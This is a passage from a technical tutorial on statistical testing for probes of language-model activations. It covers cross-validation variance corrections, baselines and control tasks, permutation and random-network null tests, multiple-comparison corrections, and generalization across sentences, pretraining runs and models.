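Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z method also divides the data into halves, but only to estimate the variance. The researcher runs the full set of random splits separately on each half. The halves share no sentences, so half the squared difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a study using half the data. The researcher averages this estimate over about ten random halvings and uses it as the variance of the result from the full data. The method should overestimate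 that variance, because results from smaller training sets usually vary more. Nadeau and Bengio call this a conjecture, though their simulations agreed with it.

Nested cross-validation, by Bates and colleagues, keeps larger training sets. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold of 40 sentences aside.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 160 sentences to get an inner estimate.
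3. Train a probe on all 160 sentences and test it on the fold set aside to get an outer estimate.
4. Square the difference between the two estimates, and subtract the variance that the outer estimate has because it uses only 40 test sentences.
5. Average the results over all five folds and many random divisions.

The inner and outer estimates differ because cross-validation has some error in estimating the trained probe's accuracy and because the test set has only 40 sentences. The researcher subtracts the variance due to the small test set from the mean squared difference between the estimates, which leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation. The researcher then multiplies the result by 4/5 because the full study has a larger sample.

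In the simulations with 1,000 features described earlier, nested cross-validation cut the share of 90% intervals that missed the average error over training sets from 30% to 14% with 90 observations, and from 22% to 10% with 200. Its intervals were about 1.5 and 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

The estimate of the mean squared error is noisy and can be negative, so Bates and colleagues keep the standard error between the ordinary value and √K times it. In the invented study these limits are 0.85 and 1.90 points. If the advantage stayed at 2.6 points, the p-value would be about 0.002 at the lower limit and 0.17 at the upper, so the researcher has to train the additional probes to learn whether the result is significant. Each random division requires 25 probes, but training logistic probes takes little compute once the researcher has saved the activations.

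Austern and Zhou's estimator, which replaces one observation at a time, also belongs to this family, but its published formula needs a correction. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the uncorrected formula makes the standard error too large by a factor of √2. Bates and colleagues had already found the intervals about 1.4 times wider than expected.

### Roth's coverage experiment

The low coverage that Roth found for fold-based intervals depends partly on how coverage was measured. For each of about 1,800 datasets, Roth withheld half the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and built a nominal 95% interval for the AUROC. The interval counted as correct if it contained the AUROC measured on the withheld half. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with the t multiplier 2.78 raised coverage from 55% to 70%.

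In a comparison of six methods, the widest intervals did best. They use the standard deviation of the fold scores rather than their standard error. Roth calls this method "Conservative-Z", but it differs from Nadeau and Bengio's method of the same name because it doesn't halve the data or require additional models.

The withheld half gives only an estimate of the true AUROC, which lowers the measured coverage of every method. If this estimate is as precise as the cross-validation estimate, the difference between the two has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. Even a perfect t interval from five independent folds would then contain the withheld estimate only about 88% of the time, and a z interval about 76%. Roth's figures of 70% and 55% are well below these values, so the intervals were too narrow, though by less than the measured coverage suggests.

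A simple model can separate the two effects. If the fold scores are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of 0.25, the predicted coverage of the withheld estimate is very close to what Roth measured:

| Interval | Measured by Roth | Predicted for the withheld estimate | Predicted for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold standard error × 1.96 | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| Fold standard error × 2.78 | 70% | 70% | 84% |
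| Fold standard deviation × 1.96 | 87% | 87% | 94% |

Under this model, the usual t interval would miss the true value 16% of the time rather than 30%, and the widest interval would be almost correct. The model also implies that the usual standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.6, close to Roth's figure of about 1.7. The model's good fit does not prove that correlation is the cause. For example, AUROC values near 1 are not normally distributed, and models trained on four fifths of the data may be slightly worse than the model tested on the withheld half.

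The 76% coverage that Roth reports for the corrected resampled t-test does not fit the model. With five fold scores, the corrected interval extends 1.86 standard deviations on either side, close to the 1.96 of the widest interval, so the two should have similar coverage. But Roth repeated the cross-validation three times for this comparison. If the corrected interval used all 15 scores, it would extend only 1.21 standard deviations, which could explain the lower coverage. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence against the corrected test on a single run with five folds.

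### The benchmark of thirteen methods

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues could measure coverage more accurately because they mostly used simulated data. They generated 500 datasets for each combination of problem, sample size and learning algorithm, and determined the true error with 100,000 additional observations. The benchmark covered 13 methods, 19 sources of data and samples of 100 to 10,000 observations. They first discarded methods whose average coverage was more than 10 percentage points too low, or whose intervals were more than about twice the ideal width.

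The corrected resampled t-test, Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z, and nested cross-validation did best overall. The conservative Z intervals were only somewhat wider than those of the corrected test, although Bates and colleagues had expected methods that halve the data to give intervals that were much too wide. For samples of up to 100 observations, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with at least 25 random divisions or conservative Z with 25 halvings. For larger samples, they recommend the corrected test with at least 25 random splits, each with 90% of the data for training, or conservative Z with fewer repetitions.

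Bayle and colleagues' sentence-level interval was narrow and took little compute, and its coverage was generally good but slightly too low. It performed poorly for decision trees, and worse as the number of folds increased. Intervals from a single split with 90% of the data for training were much wider, and their coverage was about four percentage points too low.

With fewer than 25 random divisions, the width of nested cross-validation intervals varied considerably from one run to the next. With only three, almost every standard error for a neural network came from the limits that Bates and colleagues impose rather than from the estimate itself, and coverage was worse.

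Probes have many inputs, so the most relevant experiment in the benchmark used 500 observations with 100 to 6,400 features. The three best methods kept good coverage in that experiment with a tuned sparse linear model. But the benchmark assumes independent observations, so with token labels, each sentence or document has to be treated as one observation. The main results also exclude three data sources with extreme outliers or highly correlated features, on which every method did very poorly with squared error. All three had numerical outcomes, and error measures less sensitive to outliers improved coverage considerably.

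The corrected t-test is commonly run on five cross-validation folds, but the benchmark did not test that version. The recommended version, which uses random splits, is preferable for a researcher who can still train probes. In the invented study, it would take only 25 probes, one for each random split into 180 training and 20 test sentences. The variance factor would be 1/25 + 20/180, or 0.151. If retraining barely changes the sentence scores, the standard error would typically be about 1.0 point and the p-value about 0.015.

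If only the five fold scores are available, the corrected test is the best fold-level test, provided the researcher reports its p-value as approximate. If the predictions are available but the probes can't be retrained, the sentence test supports well-founded conclusions about the five trained probes.

### Matching the test to the comparison

Datta and Miranda Soberanis used three procedures in one study because their comparisons had different kinds of dependence. They measured how much careless evaluation inflates accuracy in predicting Parkinson's disease and its severity. One dataset had 195 voice recordings of 32 people, another had 5,875 recordings of 42 patients, and a third had one blood sample from each of 59 people. Repeated recordings of one person are analogous to tokens from one sentence.

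| Comparison | What the two sides share | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by recording or by person | The data, but not the folds | A t-test with a separate Nadeau–Bengio correction for each side |
| The same two splits, using pooled held-out predictions | Every recording | A bootstrap that resamples whole people |
| Two ways of selecting genes | The folds | A corrected paired t-test |

They rejected Wilcoxon and Mann–Whitney tests on fold scores because both treat the folds as independent.

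The first two procedures gave different degrees of certainty about the same effect. Splitting the voice data by recording rather than by person raised the AUROC of the pooled predictions from 0.693 to 0.892, and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 0.087 to 0.330. Averaged over folds, the difference was 0.175, with a corrected interval of −0.021 to 0.371. Because this interval includes zero, the reported p-value of 0.039 must be one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.08.

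Part of the discrepancy may come from the small test folds. Only eight of the 32 people did not have the disease, so some folds contained only one or two of them, and an AUROC calculated from so few is unstable. Pooling the predictions avoids this. But the bootstrap keeps the trained models fixed, so its narrower interval leaves out some of the uncertainty that the corrected test is meant to include.

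The third procedure compared models that used either 50 or 1,000 gene measurements. The AUROC was 0.811 with 50 measurements and 0.844 with 1,000, and the corrected p-value for the difference was 0.486. This large p-value does not show that the two sets are equally good, so Datta and Miranda Soberanis also tested whether the smaller set was worse by less than a margin of 0.05 or 0.10. The data were compatible with a loss of up to 0.113, so a loss larger than either margin remained possible. Similarly, a nonsignificant difference in accuracy between two probes or two layers across five folds does not show that they are equally accurate.

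## What should a probe's accuracy be compared with?

Every test above needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in the invented study are nouns. Labelling every token a noun would give 25% accuracy, 47 points below the probe's 72.0%. Now suppose the 69.4% baseline is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label in the training folds and labels unknown words as nouns. Recognizing individual words could account for 44 of the 47 points. Only the remaining 2.6 points suggest that the activations also carry something else, such as context or similarities between words.

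### What each baseline tests

Beating chance rules out very little, and the common alternatives each rule out something different.

| Comparison | What the baseline can use | What higher accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The frequencies of the labels | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Shuffled labels | The same probe and activations, with no real link to the labels | The accuracy is not an artifact of the procedure |
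| Surface features | Words, spelling or length, without the language model | The activations add something to these features |
| Control task | Word identity, with a random label for each word | The probe does more than memorize words |
| Random network | The same architecture with untrained weights | Training made the property easier to decode |

A probe can do worse than always guessing the most common label, the easiest baseline to beat, because the probe itself makes a wrong assumption. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared two probes for grammatical attributes such as number and tense in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. One probe assumed that activation values follow a normal distribution. It was generally the more accurate of the two, but in some combinations, where the assumption was wrong, it did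 worse than the baseline.

A surface-feature baseline is usually much harder to beat than guessing. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026, *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*) probed 18 language models for the culture a mythological figure belongs to. With ten cultures, guessing gives 10%. A classifier that used only letter sequences in the figures' names reached 60%. The probes reached 61% to 88% at their best layers, and 17 of the 18 beat the name baseline significantly. They beat guessing by 51 to 78 points, but the name baseline by only 1 to 28. Even this smaller lead is probably somewhat too large, because each probe's result is the best of 16 to 64 layers, while the name baseline involved no choice of layer.

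The baseline is also an estimate with its own error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, trained probes to distinguish test questions that a language model might have seen in training from comparable questions it had not seen. Because the two sets of questions also differed as text, Braun subtracted a correction for this difference. The correction's standard deviation across random splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. When Braun treated the correction as fixed, the study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, but including the correction's variation raised it to 0.0745. Comparing the probe and the baseline sentence by sentence accounts for the baseline's errors on the test sentences, unlike treating a baseline accuracy from another paper as a constant.

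### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word type one of 45 tags, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. Every occurrence of a word has the same tag, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and recalling its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

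On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore weak evidence that it found more grammar in the activations. On the second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points, so the two measures rank the layers in opposite orders.

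A control task has to assign random labels by word type. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. If every token had its own random label, nothing a probe learned in training would help it label new tokens, however well it memorized words. Its held-out accuracy on the control task would stay near chance, and selectivity would always look high.

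Control accuracy also has a ceiling. Hewitt and Liang put it at the share of test tokens whose words occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. With 160 training sentences, many test words are new and the ceiling is low, so selectivity is not comparable between small and large studies.

Control tasks face two further objections. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they don't resemble natural language closely enough. In a real corpus "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control-task accuracy can come only from the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model itself, had 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure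 it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

Activations encode word identity, and the control task is easier on layers where word identity is more accessible. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this explains the small lead of ELMo's first layer in accuracy. Because a layer can gain selectivity by losing information about words, selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same activations than for ranking layers.

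Researchers can adapt the idea to shortcuts other than word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted which activations would produce a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. One control gave each position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the questions at each position, which preserved each position's success rate.

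For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC on one task was 0.524, slightly below the control with one label per position. These differences also need standard errors. A single random assignment of labels may be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to average over several.

### Running a permutation test

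The shuffled-label test in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, described earlier, is a permutation test. For a probe, such a test has six steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as cross-validated accuracy, and a way of shuffling that would make no systematic difference if the null hypothesis were true.
2. Compute the statistic with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels, leaving the activations and the folds as they are.
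4. Rerun the entire analysis, including any choice of penalty or layer, and record the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times.
6. Add one to the number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.

Each shuffled run repeats the whole cross-validation, so the null distribution already includes the dependence between folds and needs no variance correction. A test that keeps the trained probe fixed loses this advantage. In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap with a fixed probe had a false positive rate of up to 9%, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

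*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested five sets of text representations with 200 shuffles each. All five had the smallest possible p-value, 1/201, so the p-values can't show which of the five has the strongest evidence.

A part-of-speech probe can score well enough to reject this test's null hypothesis by recognizing a few common words. The test also gives no confidence interval for the 2.6-point advantage over the lookup table. That comparison needs one of the sentence-level methods described earlier.

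### Shuffles that keep sentences intact

Shuffling tokens one by one destroys the clustering of labels within sentences, which can make the null distribution far too narrow. Suppose the label is the tense of the whole sentence, half of the 200 sentences are in the past tense, and the activations carry no information about tense. All 20 tokens of a sentence have the same label and similar activations. In the extreme case, a probe gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Ignoring the dependence between folds, its accuracy would then vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

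√(0.25 / 200) = 3.5 points.

With the labels of individual tokens shuffled, the results would behave like 4,000 independent guesses, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 / 4,000) = 0.8 points.

An accuracy of 54% would be about five standard deviations above chance if we estimated the spread by shuffling labels between individual tokens, but the true figure is only 1.1. Shuffling the labels between whole sentences gives the correct, wider distribution of chance accuracies.

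Part-of-speech labels vary within a sentence, so the researcher can swap whole label sequences between sentences of the same length. Each sentence then has a realistic sequence, which preserves any tendency of neighboring labels to go together. This null also preserves positional patterns, such as a full stop at the end, so a probe needs more than a token's position to beat it. If few sentences have the same length, there may be too few possible swaps for a useful test.

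When texts come in pairs with opposite labels, the researcher can swap the labels at random within each pair. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this with pairs of true and false statements. The swap keeps the topic that the statements share and removes only the information about which one is true.

Shuffling labels within larger groups may break up smaller clusters. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) shuffles the labels that mark a protein's binding pockets, where other molecules attach, within each protein. This preserves the number of pocket labels in each protein but scatters labels that were next to each other. Similarly, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffle labels at each position, and if they shuffle each position separately, the labels within one chain of reasoning lose their correlation. The average accuracy over such shuffles is still a useful control, but the spread of accuracies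 would be too narrow to give a valid p-value.

Sometimes the correct unit to shuffle is larger than a sentence or a document. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested every probe on the 24 tasks it had not been trained on, which gave 600 pairs of tasks. Probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type. Because each task appears in many pairs, they shuffled the reasoning-type labels among the 25 tasks instead of treating the 600 results as independent. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the observed one.

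*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the same principle to attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It tests whether the same heads matter for two behaviors. If the important heads for both behaviors are concentrated in the same layers, they will overlap more than heads chosen at random from the whole model. The paper therefore shuffles heads only within layers, and the overlap is still significant in all eight models tested.

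### Random networks as null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the large number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on language models produces similar false discoveries. They ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with entirely random weights, and found that its activations correlated significantly with the reviews' sentiment and that a probe trained on them had better than chance accuracy.

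Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. It would not solve the probe's problem, because a random network's vectors still reflect which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment. The probe's accuracy therefore reflects real information in the input, but it does not show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating explanations as statistical estimates and testing them against null models. They repeat the full analysis on many randomized versions of the network and compute the p-value as in a permutation test. With 100 random networks, the results were:

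| Property and model | Comparison with random guessing | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | All layers better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Higher accuracy | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Location of places, Pythia-160M | Much better, even from word embeddings | Significantly better by the final layers |

For places, the random networks had trained word embeddings and only their later layers were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. The comparison therefore separates what the trained layers add from what the embeddings already contain.

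Other null models isolate other parts of the network. A researcher can randomize a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the model. Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the activations, but these can fail as a null model for linear probes. If the probe has the usual penalty on squared weights and the researcher does not rescale the activations, the learned weights rotate with the activations and the predictions stay exactly the same. Every null result then equals the real one, so the p-value is always 1.

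If a probe is more accurate on the trained network than on random networks, the property is easier to decode from the trained network. This does not show that the network uses the property. The network may not have specifically learned it either, because training may have made word identity easier to read, which would also help a part-of-speech probe. Running a control task on both the trained and the random networks would help test this explanation.

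A significant result can also be consistent with several incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a system in which two components each copy the input, and either copy is enough to produce the output. An explanation that names only one component predicts the system's normal behavior perfectly, whichever component it names. Researchers can't decide between these explanations by rejecting a random null model, but they can by intervening on each component separately.

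The p-value from random networks does not account for the choice of sentences. All 100 networks process the same sentences, so the null distribution shows only how accuracy varies with the random weights. A trained network might beat all 100 by half a point, which would give a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. But if the standard error over sentences were 0.85 points, the order could easily reverse in a new sample. To test whether the advantage would hold across samples, the researcher can subtract the random networks' average score on each sentence from the trained network's score, then analyze these differences by sentence.

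A probe's failure to beat the random-network baseline is not evidence that a property is absent. Méloux and colleagues note that the layers below the threshold for part of speech still contain part-of-speech information, most of it inherited from the embeddings.

### The grammaticality study

Li and Kim used a simple probe in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. It subtracts the average activation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones, then classifies a new sentence by whether its activation points in the direction of the difference.

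For each of 25 language models and each test, Li and Kim fitted 100 probes, usually on 1,600 randomly drawn sentences, and 100 null probes with shuffled labels. They counted a test as successful if mean accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher with real labels than with shuffled ones and the difference was significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. They measured significance with a Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. When they fitted probes on a mixed collection of sentences from linguistics papers and tested them on 67 datasets, the success rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

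The t-test treats the 100 runs as independent, but the runs reuse the same sentences. If each run draws 1,600 training sentences from the same 2,000, any two runs share 1,280 of them on average. When the probe trains on one dataset and tests on another, all 100 runs use the same test sentences.

Suppose a probe has no real ability to recognize grammatical sentences in a test set of 2,000. If the sentences are independent, its accuracy on them has a standard error of √(0.25/2,000), or 1.1 points, so it could easily reach 51.1% by chance. Similar probes will repeat this lucky result in every run, while the shuffled probes average 50%. If both groups have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the standard error in the t-test is

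√(2²/100 + 2²/100) = 0.28 points.

The t statistic is then about 3.9 and the p-value about 0.0001, which is still significant when multiplied by 67. With 1,000 runs, the t statistic would be about 12. The test therefore measures how precisely the runs determine the average for these particular sentences.

The 5-point margin compensates for much of this weakness because it does not shrink as the number of runs grows. In the example, it is more than four times the standard error over sentences. Li and Kim based the margin on activations from just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, when a probe has nothing to detect yet. The differences from the null at that point ranged from −2.62 to 1.65 points, and they chose 5 as a cautious limit.

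The 5-point margin gives less protection when the test set is small. Some of the study's datasets for other languages have only 280 items, so the standard error would be about 3 points and the margin less than two standard errors. An observed difference of 5 points also doesn't establish that the true difference is that large. To establish that, the lower end of a confidence interval over sentences would have to exceed 5 points. Li and Kim derived the margin from the region before the error, so their finding that probes do not succeed there partly follows from how they defined success.

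A permutation test could use the same runs without treating them as independent. The researcher would shuffle the labels of the whole dataset once, run all 100 subsets with those labels, and record the average accuracy. Repeating this several hundred times would show how much the average varies by chance. Since many of the datasets contain minimal pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs.

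A comparison with shuffled labels cannot show whether a probe detects grammaticality or something related to it. Li and Kim ran separate experiments that give more specific evidence for grammaticality. Because ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe relying on probability should then have failed on ordinary test sentences, but each model's average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points. They also tested grammaticality probes on other properties, such as plausibility and truth. These tests succeeded in 11.2% of cases, compared with 55.9% for tests between grammatical datasets.

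### Testing many layers and properties

If a researcher tests 29 unrelated layers at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. It has more power and gives the same protection against any false positive. Both can require many shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value for one layer is 0.005, which becomes 0.14 after correction for 29 layers. For any layer to be significant at the 0.05 level, the test needs at least 579 shuffles. Cao and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by 120 tests across models, relations and measures. Reaching that threshold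 requires at least 11,999 shuffles.

The maximum-statistic test avoids this problem and accounts for the similarity of layers. For each shuffle, the researcher runs the probe on all layers and keeps only the highest accuracy, then compares the real maximum with the distribution of these shuffled maxima. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* used this test for 29 layers, and none of 200 shuffles reached the real maximum, so the p-value was 1/201 with no further correction. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares layers of different models, states the general rule that the null distribution must come from the same analysis as the reported number, including the step that selects the maximum.

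Every layer must receive the same shuffled labels. Separate shuffles would make the layers' results unrelated, and the highest of 29 unrelated results tends to be higher than the highest of 29 similar ones, so the test would be too strict. When a claim depends on several layers in a row, separate shuffles would instead make the test too lenient. For example, *One Mistake, Three Layers* looks for where a property appears by requiring five adjacent layers to exceed their thresholds, and separate shuffles would make such runs look much rarer by chance than they are. The paper also sets a different threshold for each layer, because some layers make it easier for a probe to fit noise.

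A study that examines many properties and can tolerate a few false positives can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses it across layers. None of these corrections fixes p-values that are already wrong, for example because the test treated tokens as independent.

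### Choosing a layer or a seed

The maximum-statistic test corrects the p-value, but the best layer's measured accuracy still overestimates its true accuracy. Suppose 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 72%, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.56 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer's measured accuracy would average about 74.5%. The layers share test sentences, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected excess falls from 2.5 to 1.1 points, which is still large compared with an advantage of 2.6 points.

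Choosing the layer inside the training folds removes this bias. For each test fold, the researcher compares layers by cross-validation on the other four folds, then tests only the chosen layer on the test fold. The chosen layer may differ between folds. The result estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than the accuracy of one layer. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose their penalty strength this way.

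Roth measured how much choosing by test performance raises the reported AUROC in the tabular datasets described earlier. Picking the best of ten model configurations this way raised it by an average of 0.040 compared with picking one at random. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Both increases occurred in 92% of datasets.

Part of the gain from choosing a configuration is real, because some configurations are better. Assuming that differences between seeds are pure noise, Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of the gain with 2,000 rows and only 10% with 10,000. In small datasets the gain was much larger:

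| Rows | Best of ten configurations | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

These figures may not apply to probes, which have far more inputs than the median of 18 in Roth's datasets. The effect of seeds also depends on the learning method. In a separate experiment, choosing the best of 100 seeds raised the AUROC of random forests by 0.026 but had no effect on logistic regression, because its training always reached the same solution. Trying new training seeds is therefore likely to make little difference to a logistic probe, though trying new seeds for the division into folds and reporting the best result can still inflate its accuracy.

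## Does the result extend to other texts, training runs and models?

A p-value generalizes only over what the researcher sampled. In the invented study, the sentence test's p-value of 0.002 therefore applies to other sentences from the same corpus in the same language model. It does not cover legal texts, a copy of the model trained from different starting weights, or another company's model.

### One variance term for each level

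A repetition of the study could draw new units at five levels:

| Level | What a repetition would change | Number in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The sentences, within the same corpus | 200 |
| Corpus | The newspaper, genre or language | 1 |
| Probe seed | The random start of the probe's training | 1 |
| Pretraining run | The language model's random starting weights and the order of its training text | 1 |
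| Model family | The architecture, the training text and the developer | 1 |

If the units at each level are independent draws and the design is balanced, the variance of the mean advantage is approximately

a²/F + b²/R + c²/C + d²/P + s²/k.

Here the standard deviations of the true advantage are a between model families, b between pretraining runs, c between corpora and d between probe seeds, and s is the standard deviation between sentences. The denominators are the numbers of families, runs, corpora, probe seeds and sentences in the whole study. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a sentence that is hard for one model and easy for another.

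Suppose the advantage varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The only other level considered here is sentences, where s is 12 points.

| Pretraining runs | Sentences | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 200 | 0.9 |

Using a hundred times as many sentences barely helps, because it reduces only the last term. Adding four more runs helps much more. The 1.5-point spread between runs is an assumption, and it cannot be estimated from a single run. The standard error of 0.85 points from the earlier sections leaves out this spread, so it is correct only for a claim about that particular run.

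### Clark's argument about words

In 1973, Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested whether an effect would hold for new participants, but treated the words in the experiment as fixed. They then drew conclusions about language in general, although their statistics supported conclusions only about those words.

One test, F₁, averages over the words for each participant and compares participants. Another, F₂, averages over the participants for each word and compares words. Clark recommended combining them:

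min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

When there are two conditions, each F is the squared mean difference divided by its estimated variance. The combined formula, min F′, divides the same squared difference by the sum of the two variances, much as the formula above adds a term for each level. Two tests can therefore each be significant for one kind of sampling while the combined test is not. For example, if F₁ and F₂ are both 5, each has a p-value of about 0.025 in large samples, but min F′ is 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.11.

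Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated these tests and found that in extreme cases F₁ or F₂ alone gives false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little or when all participants respond similarly to the treatment. One reason is that both variances include the noise in individual responses, so their sum counts it twice.

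Carefully matching or counterbalancing the words greatly reduces the bias in F₁, as Schuurman (2011) explains in lecture slides on the debate. Scoring the probe and the baseline on the same sentences has a similar effect, but the probe's advantage can still vary from sentence to sentence.

### Mixed-effects models

Psycholinguists now usually handle both kinds of sampling with a mixed-effects model. For probes, language models take the place of participants and sentences take the place of words. If yᵢⱼ is the probe's advantage on sentence i in language model j, the simplest version is

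yᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + wⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average advantage, uᵢ is the deviation of sentence i, wⱼ is the deviation of language model j, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. The software estimates the variances of u and w from the data, and the standard error of μ includes both.

Researchers who enter accuracies instead of advantages need a random slope as well as a random intercept to generalize the advantage to new language models. The random slope lets the probe's advantage over the baseline vary between models. A random intercept alone lets overall accuracy vary but keeps the advantage the same in every model, which can make the standard error far too small.

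The method also cannot make up for having few models. One language model gives no estimate of the variance of w, and five give an estimate about as noisy as a standard deviation computed from five folds.

### Resampling training runs and test examples together

Few developers release several pretraining runs of the same model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. They also proposed a bootstrap that covers both runs and test examples:

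1. Draw 25 runs at random with replacement.
2. Draw test examples with replacement, using the same draw for every run.
3. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and use the spread of the averages as the measure of uncertainty.

To compare two treatments of the same 25 runs, the researcher uses the same draws for both. When the labels are on tokens, step 2 should draw whole sentences. Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works when there are many runs and many examples. They split the error of the average into a part from the examples and a part from the runs, and showed that the interaction between the two becomes negligible.

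Their main case study resembles probing. They trained small neural networks on the frozen activations of each BERT to predict which person a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the gender skew in the networks' predictions and the actual share of women. Accuracy was similar in all runs, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Most of this variation came from pretraining rather than from training the small networks.

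Two of the runs had significantly different bias correlations (0.37 and 0.57, p = 0.009), although the pretraining procedure was the same. If the two models had also differed in some design choice, a researcher who had only those two could easily have attributed the difference to that choice.

Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing the bias with sentences whose pronouns had been swapped: extra training on such sentences at the end, or pretraining on them from the start. The average correlation was 0.256 with the first method and 0.192 with the second. The p-value depended on what the bootstrap resampled:

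| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

With 25 runs and 60 occupations, the occupations contributed more uncertainty than the runs, so adding occupations would have reduced it more than training more models. The reverse was true in the invented example.

This bootstrap is unreliable with few runs. Resampling five runs underestimates their variance by a fifth on average, and if all five clearly favor one side, almost every bootstrap sample does too. Sellam and colleagues tested whether longer pretraining improves accuracy on a language-inference task, and the bootstrap gave a p-value below 0.001 with only five pairs of runs. The smallest p-value that a one-sided sign-flip test can give with five pairs is 0.031. The small bootstrap p-value is good evidence that the result would hold for those five pairs on new test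 examples, but weaker evidence that it would hold for new runs.

A widely studied model can also be atypical of models trained in the same way. The original BERT, which thousands of papers have studied, scored higher than all 25 reproductions on a benchmark of paraphrased questions and lower than all of them on a reading test. Differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but a single original BERT isn't enough to measure how much.

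### Five datasets as five observations

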